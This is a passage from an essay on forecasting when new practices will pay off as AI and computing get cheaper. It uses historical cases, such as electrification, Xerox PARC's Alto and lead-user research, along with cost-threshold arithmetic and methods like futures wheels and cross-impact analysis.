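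Other things also changed at about the same time. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that electrification gained momentum only after electricity rates fell substantially between 1914 and 1917. Mass immigration from Europe then ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. An investment boom let firms build new factories. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than inputs of labour and capital, but from 1919 to 1929 the gap was more than 5% a year. The improvement was too widespread to come from a few lucky industries, but electric motors don't explain all of it.

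Engineers foresaw the switch to unit drive but not how long it would take. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that unit drive would "soon be adopted for even very small machines." But group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

### When starting later means finishing sooner

Waiting can make sense even for someone with no old equipment, if the technology is improving fast enough. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when a researcher with a long calculation should put off buying a computer, assuming that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

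Suppose the job would take *N* months on a computer bought today. After a wait of *s* months, the same money buys a computer 2^(*s*/18) times as fast, so the total time until the job is finished is

*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18).

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month and shortens the job by about (ln 2)/18, or 1/26, of its length. If the job would take 26 months, the first month of waiting shortens it by about a month, so the researcher gains nothing. A longer job shrinks by more than a month, so the researcher finishes sooner by waiting.

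To find the best wait, set the derivative of the total time to zero:

1 − *N* × (ln 2)/18 × 2^(−*s*/18) = 0, so *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) = 18/ln 2 ≈ 26.

The left side of the second equation is how long the job takes once it starts. The researcher should therefore wait 26 × ln(*N*/26) months, until a new computer could do the job in 26 months.

| Length of job if started today | Best wait | Total time until finished | Time saved |
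|---|---|---|---|
| 26 months or less | None | Same as the job | None |
| 41 months | 12 months | 38 months | 3 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 66 months | 54 months |

Some scientists used the paper's result, even though it took two days to write and recommends spending the wait at the beach. *Computational Asteroseismology*, on the vibrations of stars, cites the 26-month limit as a guide to the largest calculation worth attempting. *Simulations* (2012) applies similar reasoning but warns that Moore's law, the trend behind the 18-month figure, is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. If progress stops just after a researcher decides to wait, they gain nothing by waiting.

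Faster progress shortens the cut-off. It would be five to seven and a half months if a fixed budget bought five to ten times as much computing each year, which is roughly how fast the price of AI with a given capability has fallen. But the calculation assumes that the researcher buys one computer and keeps it. Someone who rents computing and can move a half-finished job to faster machines should start immediately. With continuous upgrades, the 41-month job would take about 25 months. Most firms rent AI, so they have little reason to delay a long job they can carry over from one model to the next.

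### What a delay costs

Firms that rent still have a financial reason to wait. Suppose a task costs $50,000 today and its price falls fivefold a year, or about 12.5% a month. The result would be worth $1,000 a month to a firm until a fixed date ten years from now. If the firm starts today, it gets $120,000 of benefits for $50,000, so the practice already pays. But waiting a month saves about $6,300 and costs only $1,000 in lost benefits. The firm does best by waiting 14 months. By then the price is about $7,600, and waiting another month would save less than $1,000. The firm's net gain is about $98,000, compared with $70,000 if it starts today.

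If the result were worth $10,000 a month, a month's delay would cost more than it saved, and the firm should start at once. Learning can also justify starting early. If each month of early use taught the staff skills worth $6,000, delay would cost $7,000 a month and waiting would no longer pay. This holds only if the skills stay useful when the tools change and the firm couldn't pick them up cheaply from others later.

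Competition can push firms to start earlier than any of them would choose to alone. If only the first firm to start the $50,000 task gets the benefits, a firm that waits for a gain of $98,000 gets nothing when a rival starts today for a gain of $70,000. But rivals don't always make waiting riskier. If two researchers race to finish the 41-month calculation, the one who waits a year to buy a computer finishes three months before the one who buys today.

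### Valuable technologies that people held back

Sometimes people hold back because they think a technology is wrong or dangerous. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that slowing down a technology is more ordinary than many people in AI assume, in an essay that Matuschak summarises in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for past cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger researched the first three cases, and Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

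Italy banned nuclear power, and Korzekwa reports that safety oversight in the United States made plants ten times more expensive to build. Until about 1970, plants got cheaper as builders gained experience. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less and costs stayed high. Holding back a technology can therefore keep its cost above the threshold at which adoption pays, and a forecaster who extends the early fall in cost will expect it to spread sooner than it does.

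Another case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But researchers did not run a challenge trial of a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines through ordinary trials. Korzekwa thinks the incentives of ethics boards and regulators help explain this. If they approve a trial and a volunteer dies, people blame them, but hardly anyone blames them for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented.

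Korzekwa is mainly unsure whether the people who held back in these cases had much to gain. An earlier vaccine would have been worth a great deal to society, but Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little more from it, because demand was not changing quickly. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no power company can sell. Across the cases, Korzekwa can't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Estimates of the cost to society are also rough. Korzekwa puts the cost of blocking nuclear power at up to tens of billions of dollars a year for a country, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a range of $1 billion to $10 billion.

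If the companies had little to gain, these practices were worthwhile for society but not for the people who had to decide on them. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when a practice becomes worthwhile for the person making the decision. Korzekwa expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create than nuclear companies could, which would make AI harder to hold back.

### How far ahead is OpenAI?

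Codex is OpenAI's agent for writing software and doing other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports Codex's share of the combined output tokens that people generated with Codex and ChatGPT in the 28 days to 11 June 2026. The last column of the table covers only the final week.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex users who ran several agents at once |
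|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% | 89% |
| Other organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 33% |
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% | 36% |

The share of tokens doesn't measure the share of people who use a product or the share of work done with it, and it leaves out other companies' products. It also gives the most weight to the heaviest users. Suppose nine people in an office each generate 1,000 tokens with ChatGPT, and a tenth generates 16,000 with Codex. Codex then produces 64% of the tokens, although only one person in ten uses it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that even at OpenAI, Codex's share for the average worker was a little over 85%. The figure also doesn't cleanly separate agents from chatbots, since about 40% of Codex's turns used no outside tool and 22% of ChatGPT's turns used one.

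OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like, and the company trains them to use it. Other firms have to pay for it, and may be right to use less. They are not very far behind, though. Johnston and colleagues found that usage at other organisations resembled what OpenAI's had been in the second half of 2025. Within OpenAI, Codex's share in departments such as legal and recruiting took about three months to rise from almost nothing to 20%, then reached 75% within another month. The engineers had switched earlier and more slowly. If late starters can catch up this quickly, firms have less reason to start early just to learn.

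Johnston and colleagues suggest that agents may spread faster than electric motors did, because trying a new way of working on a computer costs far less than rebuilding a factory. But Virtualization Review (2026) points out that their figures measure use, not completed work or economic value. The Next Web adds that every figure comes from OpenAI, which sells the product.

### Why hasn't economics sped up?

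The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, who writes as paulgp, found no explosion in the number of new economics papers, even though economists write, code and analyse data, and cheap machine work should help them. Velikov's *Arin Dube Thread* summarises similar findings by another economist in March 2026. Neither National Bureau of Economic Research working papers nor submissions to top economics journals had risen above their earlier trend.

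In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) looked at many fields on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. The number of papers about AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other fields had sped up only slightly. Researchers who had posted before 2020 were putting their names on more papers a year, but their output was flat when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors.

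Counts of papers can be misleading. An apparent doubling of physics papers largely disappeared when sgnoohc (2026) counted them by the date they were first submitted instead of last revised. Economists may also be using the time they save to write better papers or to work less, neither of which would raise the count.

People may wait partly because reorganising takes time. Brand had AI models check 4,800 mathematical proofs and found that errors had become no rarer by 2025, and perhaps more common. Some were simple algebra mistakes, which suggests that many authors were not using AI to check their proofs. However, the models they had in 2025 were weaker than the ones Brand used.

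The evidence for other bottlenecks is stronger, but it comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive AI tools (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*). The number of code changes rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. These developers had already adopted the tools, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. People still had to do other parts of the job, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI is a poor substitute for that effort.

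Similar arithmetic could apply to economics. Suppose a paper takes 100 days, 30 of which go on coding, tables and drafting. If agents do that part ten times faster, the paper takes 73 days, and the economist can write 37% more papers. Even if that part took no time, the increase would be only 43%. Dube argues that AI replaces good research assistants but not good ideas, and that a shortage of assistants never held economics back. The economist Nicholas Polson had posted 258 working papers in 2026 by late August, more than one a day, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (2026). So most economists could probably produce more papers than they do if numbers were all that mattered.

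Users may also overestimate how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's early 2025 experiment thought AI had made them faster, but Dubach reports that they took 19% longer with it. Those tools are now old, and the rise in software releases shows that more recent gains are real. The value of the extra output is less certain. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in app use.

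For software, then, the bottlenecks explain more than slow adoption or mistaken users do. The figures for economics cover only finished papers, so they don't show whether the cause is a shortage of ideas or slow adoption. If economists are slow to reorganise, their output should rise over the next few years even if AI models stop improving, much as factory output did in the 1920s, but if they are short of ideas, easier drafting and coding will add little.

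## How can a forecaster find practices that are about to pay?

People have little reason to adopt a practice before it becomes worthwhile, and they may take years to adopt it afterwards. It is therefore useful to estimate when a practice will become worthwhile, even though that date doesn't show when most people will change. Forecasters can estimate the date from costs, or look for people who already live under conditions that others will face later.

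### Ranking practices by threshold

The most direct method takes five steps:

1. List practices that people now reserve for high stakes.
2. Estimate the benefit per use in more ordinary cases.
3. Estimate the full cost per use, keeping the machine's price separate from the cost of people's time.
4. Project both costs.
5. Order the practices by the date when the total falls below the benefit.

Suppose each use of a practice is worth *b*. The machine costs *m* today, its price falls *g*-fold a year, and people's time costs a constant *h*. The practice starts to pay after ln(*m*/(*b* − *h*))/ln *g* years. If *h* is larger than *b*, it never pays, however cheap the machine gets.

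Machine-checked proofs of software are an obvious candidate. Such a proof shows that a program meets a written specification in every case, whereas a test covers only the cases someone tried. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) notes that for six decades these proofs were practical for little beyond a compiler, a landmark theorem or a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. One such kernel, seL4, has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Its developers needed about a person-year to update the proof after adding one feature.

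In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also rented several cloud computers. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. When the code changed, agents typically repaired the proof in about 35 minutes.

People's time cost far more than the subscriptions. The project took Kaashoek and Zeldovich 102 days, during which they typed 6,058 prompts. As with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people still have to check that the theorem means what they want. For xv6's main theorem, that means checking about 4,600 lines of definitions, on top of an existing model of the processor. At one stage, the theorem about recovering from a crash was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had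 recorded the problem in a long design document that the two had not read in full.

The $3,000 also understates what the computing was worth. The agents ran under flat-rate subscriptions and processed 174 billion input tokens, nearly all of them stored from earlier requests. Even at ten cents per million, these tokens would have cost more than $17,000.

Small programs are cheaper to verify. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports that writing specifications for a benchmark program and trying to verify it cost an average of 62 cents in AI charges. It contrasts this with a real parser that took five months of manual work. The comparison is loose because the parser was a much larger job than a typical benchmark program.

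A second candidate is re-analysing the data from published studies with other reasonable methods to see whether the conclusions hold. In one project, 507 analysts took several years to re-analyse 100 studies, according to *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026). In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), AI agents re-analysed ten management studies for $553 in total, with a median of $56 per study. The agents listed choices the original researchers could have made, rejected the invalid ones and ran combinations of the rest.

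The results could matter to anyone relying on these studies. In one, all 216 alternative analyses gave an effect in the same direction as the published one, but about half as large. In another, 78% of the informative analyses gave an effect in the opposite direction.

A model from a second company repeated the whole procedure and reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten studies. For one study, Gao and Xiao's agents found that 10% of analyses supported the published conclusion, while the second model found 46%, because it never considered a particular control. Somebody who knows the field has to decide which version is more reasonable. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes a similar need for human work in computer science. The researchers paid about $34 for AI and estimated that it cut their effort four- to sixfold, but they still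 spent hours reviewing code, fixing errors and prompting the agent again.

This candidate covers only studies that come with usable data, and preferably code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that without the original code, the best agents exactly reproduced just over 40% of the coefficients and standard errors. Repeating a laboratory experiment is a different practice, limited by physical processes such as cell growth that cheaper tokens do not speed up. *The second half of harness design* (2026) reports that the price of GPT-3.5-level output fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in about two years. It contrasts this with a project to replicate cancer experiments, which averaged $52,574 and 197 weeks per replicated paper.

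The benefit of a re-analysis is hard to measure, but what people already pay for checking gives some indication of it. The *American Journal of Political Science* spent about eight person-hours per manuscript rerunning its analyses and preparing the materials for release, according to Inside Higher Ed. At $50 an hour, that suggests the journal thought a basic check was worth at least $400. There are also many errors to find. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers caught only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters planted in manuscripts. An agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 physics papers raised substantial concerns about roughly two-fifths of them.

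The third candidate is auditing every transaction instead of a sample. Suppose it costs $1 for a machine to compare each payment with the invoice, the contract and the delivery record. The machine flags 1% of payments, and an accountant spends $15 worth of time on each flag, which averages 15 cents across all payments. The errors they find are worth an average of 40 cents per payment. These figures are illustrative.

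For the other two candidates, only the machine costs in the table come from actual projects. For people's time, the estimates are 60 days at $1,000 a day for a proof and five hours at $100 an hour for a re-analysis. The 60-day estimate assumes that a second project could reuse much of the first one's framework. The $20,000 benefit of a proof is a guess about ordinary business software.

| Practice | Benefit per use | Machine | People's time |
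|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a program the size of xv6 | $20,000 | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| Re-analysing a study | $400 | $56 | $500 |
| Auditing a transaction | $0.40 | $1.00 | $0.15 |

If the machine's price falls fivefold a year, the order of the candidates depends on what happens to the cost of people's time.

| Practice | Starts to pay if people's time is ignored | If its cost stays the same | If its cost halves every year |
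|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a program the size of xv6 | Already | Never | In 19 months |
| Re-analysing a study | Already | Never | In 5 months |
| Auditing a transaction | In 7 months | In 10 months | In 9 months |

A forecaster who looked only at machine prices would rank auditing last, but it is the only one of the three practices that ever pays if checking stays as expensive as it is now. Better proving software would help less than its reported savings suggest. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that cut costs by up to 30.9% compared with its strongest competitor. The same percentage saving on the machine cost of the xv6 proof would take about $930 off a $63,000 job.

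Screening by a model could make re-analysis worthwhile sooner. If experts examined only the two-fifths of studies the model flagged, their time would cost an average of $200 per study screened instead of $500, and re-analysis would already pay. But Gao and Xiao found that whenever a model overlooked an important choice, the study looked more robust than it should have. It is therefore risky to skip expert review of the studies a model doesn't flag.

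The estimated benefit affects the date more than the price trend does. If auditing a transaction is worth 20 cents instead of 40, it starts to pay in 22 months instead of 10. If the machine's price falls tenfold a year instead of fivefold, the date comes about three months earlier. If the machine flags 3% of payments instead of 1%, checking them costs 45 cents per transaction, which is more than the 40-cent benefit, so the practice never pays.

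The benefit of a practice can also change over time. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) warns that the cost of producing papers may fall faster than the cost of checking them. If so, unreliable papers would become more common, and each re-analysis would be worth more.

A forecaster could have used this method on permutation tests and genome-wide scans, since people proposed both before they were affordable. The typical mistake in using it is to rank practices by the machine's price, because that is the easiest number to find. The method also misses practices nobody has thought to list, such as the blood test for Down's syndrome.

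### Looking at people with large staffs

A forecaster can lengthen the list by looking at people who already have plenty of what is about to become cheap. Hal Varian, for many years Google's chief economist, suggested that looking at what rich people have now is a simple way to forecast what people on middle incomes will have in ten years. Poorer people would get it about a decade after that. This became known as the Varian rule.

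For cognitive labour, a forecaster can look at what people with large staffs have them do. A government minister or the head of a big company may have staff who write a briefing before every meeting, mark the important parts of long documents, look for flaws in a plan before it is announced, and dispute small mistakes in bills. Most people rarely or never do these things, often mainly because of the cost.

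Suppose an assistant who costs $30 an hour takes half an hour to prepare a briefing. An executive whose time is worth $1,000 an hour recovers the $15 if the briefing saves about a minute. Someone whose time is worth $50 an hour would have to save 18 minutes, or only 36 seconds if a machine writes the briefing for 50 cents. Both also have to read it, and if that takes three minutes, the briefing has to save three minutes more. For most people, the time spent reading would then be worth more than the 50 cents, so they would probably want briefings for some meetings and not others.

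Marketing forecasters have used the same idea. In *Super rich set agenda*, Lawson (2007) predicted that certain concerns of wealthy people would influence the whole population within two to five years. These included physical and electronic privacy, and health, where Lawson expected "concierge-like medical services". In concierge medicine, patients pay a doctor extra for quick and generous access.

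Few people had a concierge doctor five years later. Private electronic communication did become ordinary, but mostly after 2012. WhatsApp, for example, finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its billion users in 2016. That nine-year wait is closer to Varian's decade than to Lawson's two to five years, and nothing suggests that ordinary users were copying the rich.

The two services spread differently because a company can give encryption to another million people at almost no cost, while a concierge doctor offers more time by taking fewer patients. If an ordinary doctor has 2,000 patients and a concierge doctor has 500, giving everyone a concierge doctor would take four times as many doctors. AI might provide some of what concierge patients pay for, such as quick answers to questions, but it would not provide more appointments with a human doctor.

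The rule also fails for goods that people value because others lack them. American Heritage's *Status Symbols Are Never Cheap* points out that some luxuries are in fixed supply, so their prices rise as the number of rich people grows. Some of the services that staff provide to powerful people are also in fixed supply. For example, an adviser who gets a client's letter to the top of an official's pile is selling a place that only one letter can have.

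Other services are valuable because a person provides them, as Starbucks found with its baristas. A letter of condolence can be perfectly worded and still disappoint if the reader learns software wrote it. A senior manager's phone call to an unhappy customer is valuable partly because the manager gave up time to make it.

A forecaster can allow for both problems by excluding practices that would lose most of their value if everyone had them, or if everyone knew a machine had done the work. Briefings and bill-checking would keep most of their value in both cases, but flattery and privileged access would not. The typical mistake with the Varian rule is to see that rich people employ someone and assume they are paying for that person's thinking.

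### Studying lead users

Rich people also need things that most people never will, such as bodyguards. In *Lead Users*, Eric von Hippel (1986) recommended looking for people who need something before most others do, rather than people who can afford it first.

In market research, companies usually ask typical customers what they want, but people find it hard to imagine uses outside their experience. Von Hippel was trying to solve this problem. *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) cites a 1942 experiment with puzzles about pouring water between jars. Among people who had learned a complicated solution, 81% used it when a simpler one would work, while nobody in the control group did.

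A lead user has a need months or years before it becomes common in a market, and stands to gain a lot from a solution. Lead users are useful because they already work under conditions that are unfamiliar to most people, though they are no better than others at imagining conditions they haven't experienced. They may have already built a solution because they could not wait for a company to sell one.

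The method has four steps:

1. Identify an important trend in the market or technology.
2. Find users who are ahead on that trend and would benefit greatly.
3. Study their needs and any solutions they have developed.
4. Test the resulting ideas on ordinary users.

Von Hippel and Glen Urban tried this on software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect a device's electronic parts. Experts told them that engineers were packing parts ever more densely. Of the roughly 178 users they contacted, 136 completed a questionnaire on how dense their boards were, how satisfied they were with existing software and whether they had built their own. The answers revealed a group of lead users, 87% of whom used a newer way of mounting small parts, compared with 56% of the other users. The lead users' wires averaged 11 thousandths of an inch wide, compared with 15 for the others. Some of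 the lead users helped design a new system, and nearly four in five of the users who later compared it with three alternatives ranked it first.

A weakness of the last step is that ordinary users have to judge a product outside their experience, which von Hippel himself argues they are bad at. Their approval is encouraging, but they might reject the idea only because it has come too early.

The best-known evidence comes from 3M, where Lilien and colleagues (2002) compared five funded product ideas from projects that used the lead-user method with 42 ideas from the company's usual methods over the same period. The average lead-user idea had forecast sales of $146 million in its fifth year, compared with about $18 million for the others. All five were expected to create major new product lines, whereas most of the others improved existing ones.

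These were 3M's own sales forecasts, and the forecasters may have been too optimistic about unfamiliar products, which have no sales history to check a forecast against. 3M also did not assign teams to the two methods at random, so more enthusiastic teams or managers may have chosen the new method.

The gap is large enough to remain even if the forecasts were much too optimistic. If the five forecasts were equal and four of the products failed completely, the average would still be about $29 million, which is more than the usual methods would average if all their products met their forecasts. But if all five failed, the advantage would disappear, and five products are too few to rule that out. The trial is reasonable evidence that lead users supply more ambitious ideas, but weaker evidence that those ideas sell.

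A forecaster could apply the method to cheap cognitive labour by looking for people who already have too much to read, check or try. The volunteers who maintain curl needed a way to screen worthless AI-written reports before most organisations had received any. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also fit the definition. They had a lot to gain from proving a kernel correct, because a bug in a kernel can undermine every program that runs on it. They also built their own tool to avoid rechecking a whole file after each small change. If ordinary firms start proving their software correct, they will probably need a similar tool.

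A typical mistake is to study people whose needs will stay unusual. A designer of spacecraft software cares far more about a rare bug than a designer of restaurant menus does, and may always. Von Hippel's method guards against this mistake by starting with a trend that is already affecting the whole market. In the circuit-board study, historical records showed that density had been rising for years. A forecaster who starts with an interesting user and then looks for a trend to justify the choice has no such safeguard.

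### Paying tomorrow's price today

Forecasters can also buy enough of an expensive resource to use it as freely as other people will when it is cheap. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) did this with computers in the 1970s.

In December 1972, *Why Alto* (Lampson, 1972) proposed building 10 to 30 personal computers at about $10,500 each. The laboratory had already spent about twice that much per person on its shared computer, so it could afford an Alto for every researcher. Giving each person a whole machine seemed wasteful when many people shared one large computer, and the design was also extravagant with memory. Filling the screen with an image took 32,000 of the machine's 48,000 to 64,000 words.

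Lampson had forecast the later cost of such a machine elsewhere that year, though not in the memo. *Personal Distributed Computing*, an account of the Alto's hardware by its main designer, Thacker, quotes an editorial in which Lampson predicted that within five years a computer as powerful as a large IBM mainframe would cost perhaps $500 to manufacture. He predicted that almost everyone who used a pencil would then use a computer.

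That price was too optimistic. Lampson (1988), in *Personal Distributed Computing*, a companion history of the software, estimates that an Alto would have cost $40,000 if Xerox had sold it in 1974. Ten years later, a personal computer with four times the memory and disk space, though only half the display, cost about $3,500, roughly an eleventh as much. PARC's policy was to start work on a new kind of system five to ten years before it could sell at an affordable price, and the bet succeeded on that timescale.

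The builders also made the opposite mistake. Thacker writes that they underestimated how fast memory chips would improve. The Alto began with 128,000 bytes of memory, and when PARC later expanded it to 512,000, programs had trouble using the extra space. A forecaster can be too optimistic about a machine's price while underestimating how fast one of its parts will improve.

PARC's researchers used the Altos for their work instead of only demonstrating them, and 200 were in daily use by the end of 1976. Alan Kay, one of the people behind the project, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) that the founders had sworn never to build a system that could not serve 100 users. The memo had proposed four kinds of use to test.

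| Use proposed in 1972 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Linking separate computers by cable | Led to Ethernet, shared printers and shared file storage |
| Office work | Text editing and email succeeded; databases and AI tools disappointed |
| Personal computing | Met nearly all the laboratories' needs, but heavy users of the Lisp programming language found the machine too small |
| Graphics | Produced several successful drawing programs; more advanced graphics took too much memory |

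Microsoft Word descends from the Alto's text editor, and Apple's Macintosh and several makes of laser printer also drew on PARC's successes. But Lampson reports that ten years of work on AI for offices produced nothing useful enough to justify its size and slowness. Although the experiment made computers abundant, the AI methods this work needed had not yet been invented.

PARC also missed the spreadsheet, which became one of the main reasons businesses bought personal computers. Lampson says this was because a research laboratory had hardly any use for one, apart from its annual budget and tracking purchase orders. The researchers had the right machine years early, but they mostly built what they themselves needed, and they didn't have an accountant's problems.

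AI companies are running something like the Alto experiment now. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If prices fall fivefold a year, the same use will cost $96 a day in two years and $19 in three. Many ordinary employers could afford $19 a day, so what OpenAI's researchers do today may show what office workers elsewhere will do in about 2029.

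Spending heavily on AI today shows less about future practices than using the Alto did. Lampson could buy roughly the machine that people would own ten years later, but extra spending on AI buys more attempts, longer reasoning and more agents, not the models of 2029. AI companies get a little closer than their customers because they can use unreleased models. Even so, their experience is a better guide to how people will use more of today's abilities than to how they will use new ones.

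AI companies' staff are unrepresentative users, as PARC's were. They write software and run experiments, work that computers can often check, and they know how the models tend to fail. They may find excellent uses for 50 agents at once and never notice what a school secretary or a small landlord would do with two. The next application as important as the spreadsheet could easily come from a trade that no AI company employs.

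OpenAI's researchers also do not pay for the AI they use, so they have no reason to avoid tasks worth less than the expected future price. Suppose a researcher has an agent write a report every morning that costs $30 and is worth $5. If the price falls fivefold, the report will cost $6, which is still more than it is worth. The typical mistakes with this method are to assume that everything people do with free AI will spread once AI is cheap, which predicts too many new practices, and to assume that everyone has the same needs as a laboratory.

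A better experiment would recruit people from many trades and charge them the price the forecaster expects in, say, two years. If the price falls fivefold a year, participants would pay 4 cents for every dollar of AI they used, and the experimenter would pay the rest. Ten people who each used $500 worth a day for 60 working days would pay $12,000 between them, and the experimenter would pay $288,000. Participants would also have to do real work and spend their own time or money checking it. The forecaster would record which practices people were still paying for in the last month, once the novelty had worn off.

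## How can a forecaster anticipate how others will react?

A letter that cites the right planning rules helps a resident most when few other people can write one. It helps less once other residents send similar letters, the council changes how it reads them and developers prepare replies. Forecasters have tried to anticipate such reactions by drawing chains of consequences, acting out conflicts and building small versions of future markets. Researchers have tested some of these methods against real outcomes, but not the most popular ones.

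### Chains of consequences

Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971 as a graduate student. Glenn (2021), in *The Futures Wheel*, describes it as structured brainstorming:

1. Write a trend or event in the middle of a page.
2. Ask what follows directly from it, and write the answers in a ring around it.
3. Set the original event aside, ask what follows from each answer, and write the results in a second ring.
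4. Add further rings in the same way, then remove anything implausible.

Suppose software drafts objections to planning applications for free. Part of the wheel might look like this:

| First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| More residents object | Council staff take longer over each application | Developers appeal because the council missed its deadline |
| Objections cite planning rules more accurately | Developers change their designs before applying | Developers use software to predict objections and draft replies |
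| Many letters make the same points | Councils use software to group similar letters | Campaigners have their software vary the letters |

Some effects feed back into earlier ones. If campaigners vary their letters enough to defeat the grouping software, council staff have more to read again. Glenn's example is a new road, which brings more drivers, then congestion, then more roads. A wheel can also contain contradictions, such as better objections leading to more refusals while better designs lead to more approvals. Glenn thinks these can be useful because they show where people could respond to the same event in different ways.

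A group can easily miss effects that depend on everyday habits. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews recommends looking at the technology itself, the skills and rules people need to use it, and what it means to them. One hospital introduced a computer system for doctors' orders to reduce errors, but patient deaths rose. In the planning example, councillors may take a letter as a sign that a neighbour cares about a proposal, and may stop doing so when letters take almost no effort to write.

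The wheel's main weakness is that it doesn't show when each effect will happen or how likely it is. Some groups add an effect only if everyone finds it plausible, which excludes wild guesses but doesn't make the remaining effects accurate. Even when each step is plausible, a chain of them soon becomes unlikely. If each step has a 70% chance of following from the one before, all four steps in a chain will happen only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the time. For the whole chain to have a 70% chance, each step would need a chance of about 91%.

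With three answers to every question, the third ring of the wheel has 27 entries. If each step has a 70% chance of happening, about nine of those entries would happen, but a forecaster can't tell from the wheel which ones. An effect deserves more attention if several chains lead to it. If two independent chains each have a 24% chance of producing a wave of appeals, the chance that at least one does is 42%.

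### Adding probabilities

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 to estimate how future events affect one another's chances. An early version was a game for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card described an event, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the chances of others.

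Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, sets out a fuller procedure, shown here with invented figures for the planning example:

1. Estimate each event's probability by a given year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that objections double, a 40% chance that most councils use grouping software and a 10% chance that the government introduces a fee for objecting.
2. Estimate how each event would change the chances of the others. If objections double, the chance of grouping software might rise to 60% and the chance of a fee to 15%. If councils use the software, the chance of a fee might fall to 5%.
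3. Check that the estimates are consistent.
4. Have a computer take the events in random order, decide by chance whether each one happens and adjust the odds of the others. Repeat this many times and count how often each event happens.

The third step can expose mistakes. If a forecaster expects objections to double in 50 out of 100 possible futures and councils to adopt the software in 40, then at most 40 of the 50 futures with doubled objections, or 80%, can include the software. A forecaster who had put that share at 90% would have to revise at least one of the three estimates.

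The computer combines effects by multiplying odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Doubled objections multiply the odds of a fee by about 1.6, and grouping software multiplies those odds by about 0.47. If both happen, the chance of a fee is about 8%, compared with 15% with doubled objections alone. One reaction can make another less necessary, which a forecaster can easily miss on a wheel.

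Filling in a cross-impact table takes a lot of work. Ten events require 90 judgements about how one event affects another, and 40 require 1,560. Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." He also calls it "unproved" that people estimate these conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones. Futures wheels and cross-impact tables are therefore better for finding possible reactions than for predicting which will happen.

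### Acting out a conflict

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested several methods on real conflicts. In one conflict, Iraq and Syria came close to war in 1975 over a Syrian dam that reduced the flow of the Euphrates. Green disguised the names and asked people to choose the most likely decision from a list that included war, an attack on the dam and a voluntary release of water.

The table combines results on eight conflicts from Green (2005), *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, and Green and Armstrong (2007), *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*.

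| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Picking at random | 28% |
| Students using their own judgement | 31% |
| Experts in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice | 31% |
| Experts using their own judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 62% |

In the role-plays, students took the parts of the people involved and negotiated with one another, and their decision became the forecast. According to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), 492 people produced 105 of these forecasts, or nearly five people per forecast. Collecting five separate opinions would not have worked as well. Most students using their own judgement chose the right decision in only two of the eight conflicts, whereas the combined role-play forecasts were right in seven.

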